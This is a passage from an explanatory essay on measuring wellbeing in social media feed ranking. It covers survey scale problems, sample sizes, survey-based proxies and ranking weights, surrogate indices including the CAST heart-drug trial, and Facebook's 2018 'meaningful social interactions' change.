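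Philosophers, notably Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron, complain that a questionnaire can pass all these tests without anyone having said what wellbeing is. Someone who assumes that wellbeing should rise with income would take Kapteyn's results as support for measuring life evaluation rather than feelings, while a hedonist would conclude that income does little for wellbeing. Researchers can't settle this from the data, because they need a theory of wellbeing to know which correlations to expect. Fabian (2017), in *The atheoretical invalidity of life satisfaction scales*, objects that researchers want a measure free of theory but make hidden assumptions to interpret it.

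The OECD avoids part of this problem by saying that its questions measure "subjective well-being", meaning how people experience and evaluate their lives. It treats this as only one component of wellbeing, alongside others such as health and safety. This is reasonable for a statistical office, which can publish a dozen indicators side by side. An AI team that picks one number as its target can't do the same, because it has to claim that this number matters most. The team would do better to name its metric after what respondents were asked about, such as "satisfaction with life", than to call it "wellbeing".

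### Adaptation and different uses of the scale

People's ratings of their life satisfaction often return to roughly their old level after good or bad events. Most researchers interpret this as adaptation, meaning that people get used to their new circumstances. Fabian, in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming*, suggests that people may instead change what the numbers mean. Suppose someone moves from Tonga to New Zealand and becomes more satisfied, but also discovers possibilities she had never considered. Her idea of a 10 is now higher, so she gives the same number as before. If asked whether she was more satisfied than in Tonga, she would say yes.

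The OECD's longer set of questions partly addresses this by asking people how satisfied they were a year ago. A researcher can compare this answer with the one they gave at the time. A difference suggests that they now use the scale differently, though it could also come from faulty memory.

Two people can also use the scale differently on the same day. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. The workers' ratings still differed substantially, and the differences correlated with demographics. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some people round to a few favourite numbers, and that this habit varies with education, which makes schooling look less beneficial than it is. Researchers can correct for some of these differences.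 In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants rated the lives of fictional people, which shows how each participant uses the numbers.

When a company tests its own product, random assignment deals with most of these differences between people, because generous and grudging raters end up in both groups in similar proportions. The differences remain a serious problem for comparisons between countries or age groups. Random assignment does not solve Fabian's problem, though, because the product itself may change how users interpret the scale. A feed full of other people's holidays could lower the average rating by making users less satisfied or by raising their idea of a 10, and the average alone would not show which had happened.

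### When relabelling the scale reverses the result

Averaging answers assumes that the steps between them are equal. But a survey that offers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" only gives an order. In this invented example, 100 users of an old feed and 100 users of a new one answer the question:

| Answer | Old feed | New feed | Usual label | Alternative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
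| Not too happy | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretty happy | 70 | 40 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Very happy | 20 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average, usual labels** | 1.10 | 1.20 | | |
| **Average, alternative labels** | 1.45 | 1.40 | | |

The new feed scores higher with the usual labels and lower with the alternative ones, even though both sets keep the answers in the same order. This reversal is possible because the new feed has more people at both ends of the scale.

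Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects nearly all research on happiness. Economists often try to avoid arbitrary labels by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve, which the survey cuts into bands. This doesn't solve the problem. Suppose group 1 has a slightly higher mean (μ) than group 2, but group 2 has a larger standard deviation (σ). Now replace each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. Everyone keeps the same place in the order, but the gaps at the top widen. Each group's average becomes e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), which rises with the spread as well as the mean, so group 2 overtakes group 1 once

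c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With means of 1.0 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, the ranking reverses at c = 0.45. This is well below the c of about 1.29 at which, by Bond and Lang's calculation, happiness would be as skewed as US incomes. The ranking would be safe from reversal only if the two standard deviations were exactly equal. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and concluded that none could be established without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

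One reply is to compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, who stays there however one stretches the scale. But medians of survey answers rarely change, so the OECD recommends averages. In the example, both medians are "pretty happy". Statistical models can estimate the median of the underlying happiness more finely, but they again require an assumption about how that happiness is distributed.

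Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, show that relabelling a scale can reverse a result only if the effect differs between happier and unhappier people. A simple test is whether the new feed lowers the share of people at or below each point on the scale below the top. If it does, no relabelling can reverse the result. The feed in the example fails because it raises the share at the bottom from 10% to 20%, while cutting the share at or below "pretty happy" from 80% to 60%. A company should want to know this even if relabelling is not a concern, because a higher average is not a clear success if more people are unhappy.

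A reversal may also be possible in theory but only under a strange reading of the scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, spaced to reflect how they had used them. The researchers then scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a single gap that takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, and few people exceeded 0.5. Reversing the example requires a score of at least 0.33, about twice the average.

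Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling of the response scale, but only 25% did so under relabellings no more unusual than people's average use of the scale. Such reversals were almost non-existent among the statistically significant results that the papers' conclusions relied on. This largely answers Bond and Lang's doubt about whether wellbeing data can show that something helps or harms.

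Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the relative sizes of effects on life satisfaction, such as the harm of unemployment compared with the benefit of income, changed considerably even with modest changes to the numbers assigned to survey answers. A company can be fairly confident that a clear improvement in life satisfaction is real, but it has much less basis for deciding how much revenue or watch time to give up for it. Setting the weights in a ranking formula requires such decisions.

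### How many people a survey needs

The most practical difficulty is that the effects are small. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which some users deactivated Facebook. Quitting for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). Quitting before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. People knew whether they had quit, so their expectations may explain part of the improvement.

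According to *The econometrics of happiness* (2018), one SD of life satisfaction in rich countries can be as little as 1.5 points on the 0–10 scale. An effect of 0.09 SD would then be about 0.14 points, equivalent to one person in seven moving up one point and nobody else changing.

To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

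n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. An effect of 0.09 SD needs about 1,900 people per group, and 0.06 SD needs about 4,400. Most changes to a feed are probably milder than quitting it, so their effects could be smaller still. An effect of 0.03 SD needs about 17,400 people per group, because d is squared and halving the effect quadruples the sample.

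Asking the same people before and after the change reduces the sample needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.6, the first accounts for 36% of the variation in the second, and the required sample falls from 1,900 to about 1,240. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used before-and-after scores in a trial that hid toxic posts, and detected a 0.15 SD rise in symptoms with 664 people. Without the earlier scores, the formula gives a required sample of about 1,400.

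A large platform has enough users for any of these samples, but it has to persuade them to answer. If one in twenty answers, collecting 17,400 responses in each of the two groups means interrupting nearly 700,000 people. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't, and if the new feed affects who responds, the comparison is no longer fair even though the company assigned the groups at random. *Dependent Variables*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's plan for testing alternative feeds, leaves out outcomes the organisers wanted to measure because people will answer only so many questions. The organisers were much more willing to add behavioural measures, which "do not take a toll on the user".

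A team can record clicks from every user without a survey. With a million people in each group, the same formula gives a detectable effect of about 0.004 SD, less than a twentieth of the effect of quitting Facebook in 2018. Suppose a team tests a new feed for two weeks and also surveys 500 people in each group. The click data show a small but definite rise. The survey shows no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the feed is harmless, since a survey of that size would miss an effect of 0.09 SD about 70% of the time. Still, a rise in clicks with no detected harm looks like a good reason to launch. If the team decides every launch this way, clicks will determine nearly all of them, even if nobody on the team believes clicks matter more than wellbeing, because the survey is almost never precise enough to justify a different decision.

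A company can get around this by running larger surveys less often. For example, once a year it could compare most of its users with a group that received none of that year's changes. The comparison could show that the changes together made people lonelier, but not which change was responsible.

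## Building a proxy and putting it into the objective

A company can learn from a yearly survey that its feed makes people lonelier, but its ranking software needs a number for every post. Platforms get these numbers by asking some users about individual posts and training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. They then add this prediction to the ranking formula alongside the predicted likes and replies.

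### From a question to a prediction

These item-level surveys are common. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on were already using them. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example from Meta, explaining how researchers there built a proxy for a feed of personalised videos.

They began by writing a question about how likely people are to return to the app "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The wording matters a great deal. Participants in the workshop had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would make other people angry. They also said that when people rate whether something was "worth your time" on a five-point scale, it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5, because the bar is low.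 One YouTube survey avoided this problem by using one "not good" option and four that ran from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

The software then showed the question after randomly chosen videos, including ones that people had skipped, and collected 63,708 answers from 18 countries. Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over likes, since a small minority of users produces most of the likes. Many people ignore surveys, though, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond. If new users answer half as often as old ones, for example, each new user's answer counts double. This corrects only for characteristics that the company has on record. If people who are annoyed with the app close the question more often, the weighted results will still overstate how contented users are.

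Finally, the researchers trained a model on the answers. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as 1 and the two "unlikely" answers as 0, and dropped the neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. The model estimates the probability of a 1 from what the company knows about a user and a video, such as the topic, the user's habits and the predicted chance of a like. Stray said in an interview for Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that predicting a survey answer isn't really any different from predicting a click.

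The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, and several said the same model works better for some subjects or users than for others.

A company that surveys users about what is good still chooses the question. Some platforms test wordings until the answers match their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use this method to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

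*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) says that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time, so a company that took these answers at face value might spread more of it. But when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Both could be true if people overrate false posts in surveys but are even more inclined to comment on and share them.

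### Adding the prediction to the formula

The ranking formula from the first section simply gets another term, for the predicted survey answer:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P("worth my time")

Here are three invented posts, with a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies:

| Post | Like | Reply | "Worth my time" | Score with survey weight 0 | Score with survey weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
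| Neighbours' row about parking | 10% | 8% | 20% | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Friend's news about a new job | 25% | 4% | 70% | 0.65 | 2.05 |
| Stranger's joke | 40% | 1% | 45% | 0.50 | 1.40 |

Without the survey, the argument about parking ranks first. The friend's news takes the lead once the survey weight passes 0.5, and the joke overtakes the argument at 1.6, so at a weight of 2 the argument ranks last. If the team set the weight at 0.3, it could truthfully say that its feed now takes account of what people find worthwhile, even though the order of these three posts would not change.

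Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models. Meta sorts the main ones into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The "worth your time" survey prediction is in the middle group, along with likes and comments. The list does not give the weights, so an outsider can't tell from it how often the survey changes what anyone sees.

### Caps and constraints

Giving a prediction a large weight also magnifies its errors. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* describes a 2023 formula in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. Overestimating the chance of a reply by one percentage point therefore raised the score as much as overestimating the chance of a like by 54 points.

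One remedy is a *cap*, a limit on how much any one prediction can add to the score. If replies could add at most 0.30 in the example, the scores without any survey would be 0.40 for the row, 0.55 for the friend's news and 0.50 for the joke. This gives the same order as a survey weight of 2. The drawback is that the formula then adds the same amount for a 3% chance of a reply as for a 30% chance.

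Bakhshi and colleagues used a cautious version of this. They left the existing score alone and added an adjustment that depends on p, the predicted probability that a user would say she is likely to return:

- a fixed bonus if p is above 0.76
- a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p if p is below 0.38
- nothing in between.

They chose these thresholds so that about 80% of the predictions that earned a bonus, and 60% of those that earned a penalty, would be right. A video with a prediction of 0.99 gets no larger bonus than one with a prediction of 0.77. This makes sense when the model is weak, because its highest predictions are often partly luck. A later section covers what happens when a system optimizes a proxy too strongly.

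A *constraint* sets a limit and lets the software maximise everything else within it. For example, the company could require the posts at the top of each feed to have an average "worth my time" probability of at least 50%, and rank by likes and replies subject to that. Engineers can often do this by finding the smallest survey weight that meets the requirement. The weight might be zero on a day when friends have posted plenty of news, and high on a day when the feed is full of arguments about parking. A constraint therefore suits a goal that people can have enough of. If more is always better, a fixed weight is more suitable.

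Cunningham says that companies set "goals and guardrails", but that these are always flexible, and he thinks they partly serve to motivate teams. He would use plain weights, because most changes move a metric by only a few percent, and over so small a range its value to the company changes roughly in proportion. That is reasonable for advertising revenue but less convincing for harm, where a company may want to refuse any increase, however much other metrics improve.

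Weights can also vary by subject. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop had special rules for political and health content. Other adjustments have little to do with how much anyone values a post. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* found two such rules in a 2026 version of X's code. One multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a factor such as 0.7, and the other marks down repeated posts by the same author. Either rule could cancel the effect of a small survey weight.

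### Why the best weights are hard to find

Most platforms would like to know which weights maximise retention, meaning how many people are still using the product months later. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to work them out. The difficulty is already visible with two signals. Let e be a post's predicted engagement and q its quality score, both in standard deviations. If everything follows a bell curve, Cunningham's formula for the best estimate of how much the post helps retention is

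[(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ and ρ_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with the post's contribution to retention, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose ρₑ is 0.3 and ρ_q is 0.1. If engaging posts tend to be of low quality, with γ at −0.3, the best weights are 0.36 on engagement and 0.21 on quality. If γ is +0.4, they are 0.31 and −0.02. ρ_q is the same in both cases, but in the second, engagement already carries the information that quality provides about retention, so quality adds almost nothing. A team therefore can't set the weights one at a time. The version of X's formula that codepointer describes combines 19 signals, which have 171 pairwise correlations.

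The correlations with retention are the hardest to estimate, since nobody can observe how much a single post contributes to someone's decision to stay. Engineers can look for patterns in past behaviour, but people with a lot of free time both like more posts and come back more often, so likes will seem to cause visits. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, most of whom thought this sort of bias was unavoidable. It cites a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements. A range of methods based on past behaviour often got the long-term effect wrong, sometimes including its direction.

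Experiments avoid this bias, and large platforms run at least 10,000 of them a year. But most last two weeks or less, and a team needs at least as many long experiments as it has signals to weigh. Chance differences between groups can also mislead the team. If one group has keener users, it will have more likes and more return visits even if the new feed does nothing, so comparing many experiments will make likes appear to drive visits. Sigerson and colleagues note that the same pattern appears in fake experiments, where analysts randomly assign users to groups and change nothing. Randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then comparing likes in one half with visits in the other, removes this error, but the team still needs enough long experiments.

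These problems arise with visits, which every platform logs. A company trying to find the weights that minimise loneliness would face them with far less data.

### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in people's answers (0.2 squared). This sounds useless, but a feed selects from a large pool. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the average gain from selecting by the prediction is

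gain in the survey answer = correlation × average prediction of the chosen posts, both in SD

Suppose the software shows the five posts with the highest predictions out of 500 candidates, or the top 1%. On a bell curve, the top 1% averages 2.67 SD above the mean, so the answers improve by 0.2 × 2.67, or about 0.53 SD. Roughly seven in ten of the chosen posts would get an above-average answer, compared with five in ten if the software chose at random. Selecting the top 10% would improve the answers by 0.35 SD. These are standard deviations of answers about posts, so they can't be meaningfully compared with the effects on life satisfaction in the last section.

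A better model would increase the gain more than a bigger pool would. Raising the correlation to 0.4 would double the gain to 1.07 SD, whereas choosing the top 0.1% instead of the top 1% would raise it only to 0.67 SD.

No platform ranks by a survey prediction alone, so the real gain is smaller. If the final score has a correlation of 0.5 with the survey prediction, and its other components are unrelated to the survey answer, the gain halves to 0.27 SD. If those components favour posts that people later call a waste of time, the gain shrinks further.

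### Correlations do not chain

The survey answer is still only a measure of a moment. Suppose that it has a correlation of 0.3 with what the company cares about, which is how much a post helps or harms the reader's wellbeing. It is tempting to multiply the two correlations, get 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and conclude that selecting the top 1% improves wellbeing a little, by 0.16 SD. But the two figures do not determine the third. If a is the correlation between proxy and survey, and b the correlation between survey and wellbeing, the correlation between proxy and wellbeing can be anything in the range

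ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, this ranges from −0.87 to +0.99. The result is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is more than 1, and here it is 0.13. Two correlations of 0.7 would give 0.98, which is still slightly too low.

This could happen on the imaginary app. People might say that news from friends and pictures of strangers' glamorous holidays are both worth their time, even though the news makes them less lonely and the pictures make them lonelier. If friends' news is more common and more valued, good survey answers will go with lower loneliness overall. But the model may learn to recognise mainly the holidays, because they look much alike, while the value of a friend's news depends on a history that the software doesn't know. Ranking by the model's predictions would then raise the survey score and make people lonelier, and the company would see only the higher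 score. If the correlation between the proxy and wellbeing were −0.1, choosing the top 1% of posts by the proxy would improve the survey answers by 0.53 SD and lower the posts' effect on wellbeing by 0.27 SD.

This has happened on real platforms. Cunningham notes that engagement and quality are both positively correlated with retention, yet engaging posts tend to be of lower quality.

The extreme values in the range are improbable, and most carefully chosen proxies are probably better than nothing. But multiplying the correlations is right only if, among posts that get the same survey answer, the prediction has no further connection with wellbeing. The holiday pictures break that condition, and so do many medical treatments.

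### When a short-term proxy can replace a long-term outcome

Doctors often can't wait to see whether a treatment prolongs life, so they use a *surrogate*, a short-term result such as the size of a tumour. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain when several surrogates can together replace the later outcome. Their method needs a short experiment to show how a change affects the surrogates, and older records, experimental or not, to show how the surrogates relate to the outcome.

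In the simplest version, an analyst multiplies the two and adds up the results. Suppose that in a two-week test a new feed leads to 0.4 more conversations with friends per week and 5 more minutes of late-night use. In older records, each extra weekly conversation goes with a loneliness score 0.10 points lower after six months, and each extra late-night minute with one 0.004 points higher. The predicted effect on loneliness is 0.4 × (−0.10) + 5 × 0.004 = −0.02, a very slight improvement. This prediction is the change in the *surrogate index*. It is correct if three conditions hold:

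- **Unconfoundedness.** Who gets the new feed has nothing to do with how they would have fared anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same background and the same short-term results, those who had the new feed end up no more or less lonely than those who did not. The feed must affect loneliness only through conversations and late-night use.
- **Comparability.** Conversations and late-night use predict loneliness in the same way in the older records as among the people in the test.

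Of these conditions, a company can guarantee only unconfoundedness. Athey and colleagues prove that these two sets of data cannot show whether the conditions hold, because neither contains both the change and the outcome. Hidden differences between people can break surrogacy even if the feed affects the outcome only through the measured results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such differences make estimates of long-term benefit too high, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

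The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicting them with records from three others. Estimates from six quarters of data came close to the programme's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index using one month of data matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue. Decisions that aimed directly at revenue over the first one to six months had no detectable benefit.

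In both cases, though, the new programme or policy resembled what had produced the older data. Athey and colleagues give an example where it does not. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. An advertiser who uses those records to predict sales from clickbait will overestimate them, because many people who click on clickbait don't buy. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

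### The heart drugs that worked on the surrogate

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved heart drugs that killed people. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after one of the study drugs had suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure.

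*Preliminary report* (1989) records that after an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the full count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients who took the drugs.

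Surrogacy failed even though the trial was randomised and the surrogate did predict death. The drugs affected the risk of death by some other route, and no amount of data on heartbeats would have revealed it. The same caution applies to the lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the result to many heart conditions that the trial had never covered, which assumes without evidence that those conditions are comparable to the ones it did.

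Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-term effects on platforms rarely reverse later. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Workshop participants also said that an elaborate index often predicts a long-term outcome no better than an early measurement of the same outcome, such as first-week visits when the outcome is visits after six months.

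This is good evidence that not every proxy will backfire, but it is less reassuring for a company that cares about wellbeing. The outcomes were commercial, and participants did expect reversals in three areas, including changes to the quality or relevance of content. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually came back less. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. A team that wants to improve people's lives through a feed will mostly make changes of this kind.

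A surrogate can also stop being useful when people optimize for it. One participant gave the example of a team that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer show that people like the product.

Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results across several studies. Building one for loneliness would take a series of long experiments in which researchers also asked people how lonely they were. Sigerson and colleagues found only seven platforms that run any tests of a single feature for three months or more.

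### A proxy for coming back

Retentive Relevance, the survey proxy from Meta, has been tested more than most. Bakhshi and colleagues checked if people's answers predicted whether they would watch videos on the app the next day. A model given a user's history and behaviour that day was right 78% of the time, and adding her Retentive Relevance answer raised this to 83%. Questions about whether a video was worth her time or matched her interests did not detectably improve the predictions.

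Those results used real answers, but the live feed had to use predicted ones, and the gains were far smaller. In a 14-day experiment, visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Among 1,000 people who open the app ten times a week, that is three more visits a week in total. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports a somewhat larger effect at Pinterest, where a proxy based on whether people go back to things they saved increased active users by 0.1%. Meta's change had a clearer effect on complaints than on visits. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%, so people probably saw fewer videos that they disliked.

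None of this measures wellbeing. If the app had asked Nina, the bus driver, at 1 a.m. whether she would come back for more comedy sketches, she might well have said "very likely", and she would have been right. The model would then have learned to show more sketches to people like her, including people who would rather have slept. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not "establish longer-run user value effects". Of the three questions they tested, "worth your time" comes closest to asking whether a video benefited the viewer, but a company that chooses its survey by how well the answers predict return visits would have dropped it.

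## What happened when Facebook and YouTube changed their metrics

Meta built its Retentive Relevance survey to predict whether people would come back. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, had a more ambitious goal. It said it would rebuild its feed for people's wellbeing, even if they spent less time on it. Outsiders know more about this attempt than about any similar one because internal documents were leaked. YouTube began changing its metrics earlier, in 2012, with the more modest aim of showing people videos they would find satisfying.

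### The research behind "meaningful social interactions"

In *Hard Questions*, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) reviewed the academic evidence and concluded that the effects of social media depend on how people use it. Passive use, such as scrolling through posts, seemed to make people feel worse, while active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends, seemed to help them. In one experiment, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially if they were talking to close friends.

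This evidence supported only conversation between people who know each other, not activity in general. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people had to interact one to one to benefit, and broadcasting a status update to everyone was not enough. Another study that Ginsberg and Burke cite found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, even though liking a post is also a form of activity.

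Later research has given little support to the distinction between active and passive use. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed 40 survey studies in 2022, and most did not show the expected pattern of higher wellbeing with active use and lower wellbeing with passive use. One likely reason is that the categories are too coarse, since active use includes both comforting a friend and insulting a stranger.

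In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave product teams the goal of encouraging "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), written by the head of the News Feed, explained that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. It would also put posts from friends and family ahead of public ones. But the examples of good posts included news articles that prompt a lot of discussion, and live videos, which got six times as many interactions as ordinary videos. Even in its public explanation, Facebook treated the amount of discussion as a sign that it was meaningful.

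The best-known figure for what Facebook gave up comes from updates made shortly before it changed the feed's ranking, so it is not evidence about how well the new ranking worked. In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg estimated that updates in the last three months of 2017 had cut time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. The updates included showing fewer viral videos (Facebook, 2018). The company's finance chief told investors that passive video earned relatively little for the time people spent on it, so the fall cost Facebook less revenue than it might seem.

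Facebook had another reason to want more comments. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked internal documents to report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. A formula that rewarded comments could serve both purposes as long as they did not conflict.

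### What earned points

Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had for years asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. He said it would now ask them about interactions, including conversations away from Facebook about something they had seen there. In 2020, Stray reasonably inferred from public statements that the software learned to predict these answers.

The leaked documents describe a cruder measure. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook measured success with a point system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The panel may have helped to set these numbers, but a comment earned its points whether or not anyone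 had found the exchange meaningful.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes and far more than two sisters would generate by catching up under a holiday photo.

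The formula was thus several steps removed from wellbeing. Active use stood in for wellbeing, interactions that people call meaningful stood in for active use, and comments and reshares stood in for those interactions. Each proxy plausibly correlates with what it replaced, but that does not mean that comments and reshares correlate with wellbeing. The last step also added a large group of interactions that the original research had never covered.

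The emoji reactions show the problem on a smaller scale. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on internal documents, describes how Facebook made every reaction, including "angry", worth five likes in 2017, on the theory that a reaction shows stronger feeling than a like. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Staff repeatedly proposed lower weights for the reactions more common on such posts, including "angry", but Facebook kept all the reactions equal, at four likes from 2018 and later one and a half. In September 2020 it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

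Facebook could ignore "angry" reactions without much effect on anything else because they made up a tiny part of the total points and were concentrated on the worst posts. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have come to only about 2.1 billion points, against 63 billion for likes and 55 billion for "love". Comments were a harder case because they were worth far more and many of them were what the company wanted.

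Facebook also had software that demoted bad posts, typically by halving their scores. This usually worked, since the average post scored a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few posts scored a billion, which was enough to put them at the top of the feed even after halving.

### What the change did to people and to publishers

The new ranking did fairly well by the company's own standards. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests in August 2018. People also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

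Evidence on whether users liked the new feed is mixed. When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking raised satisfaction slightly, with 0.5% more people giving the highest rating. The test is better evidence because it compared people with and without the new ranking, whereas the survey answers could have reflected anything else that annoyed users in 2018.

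The more serious complaint was that the change affected what people posted. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report in which the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages.

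None of this proves that the ranking was to blame. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic and had an interest in complaining, the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and Nieman Lab notes that the same articles might have risen anyway. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, it also said that engaging with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing than the alternative. The most convincing evidence against the formula comes from Facebook's own tests, because the company changed one part of the ranking and watched what happened. False content spread less when Facebook reduced the reward for long chains of reshares, and also when it stopped counting angry reactions.

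Stray complained that there was no public evaluation of the change, but Facebook had evaluated it privately. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users of the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. The survey found no difference in general wellbeing.

The survey was large enough that, even if only a tenth of those people were in the comparison group, it could have detected an effect of about 0.03 SD, a third of the effect of quitting Facebook for four weeks in 2018. So the change probably did not make the average user noticeably happier or unhappier. Facebook had said it was making the change to make users happier.

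But this kind of comparison cannot detect the harm that publishers and parties described. When a party makes its posts angrier to suit the formula, people whose feeds still use the old ranking see those angrier posts too, so the difference between the two groups stays near zero. To measure this effect, a company would have to change the ranking for whole countries or communities and compare those. The survey also asked about people's own lives, so it would have missed damage to politics that left individual readers feeling much the same.

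### Removing the weights for political posts

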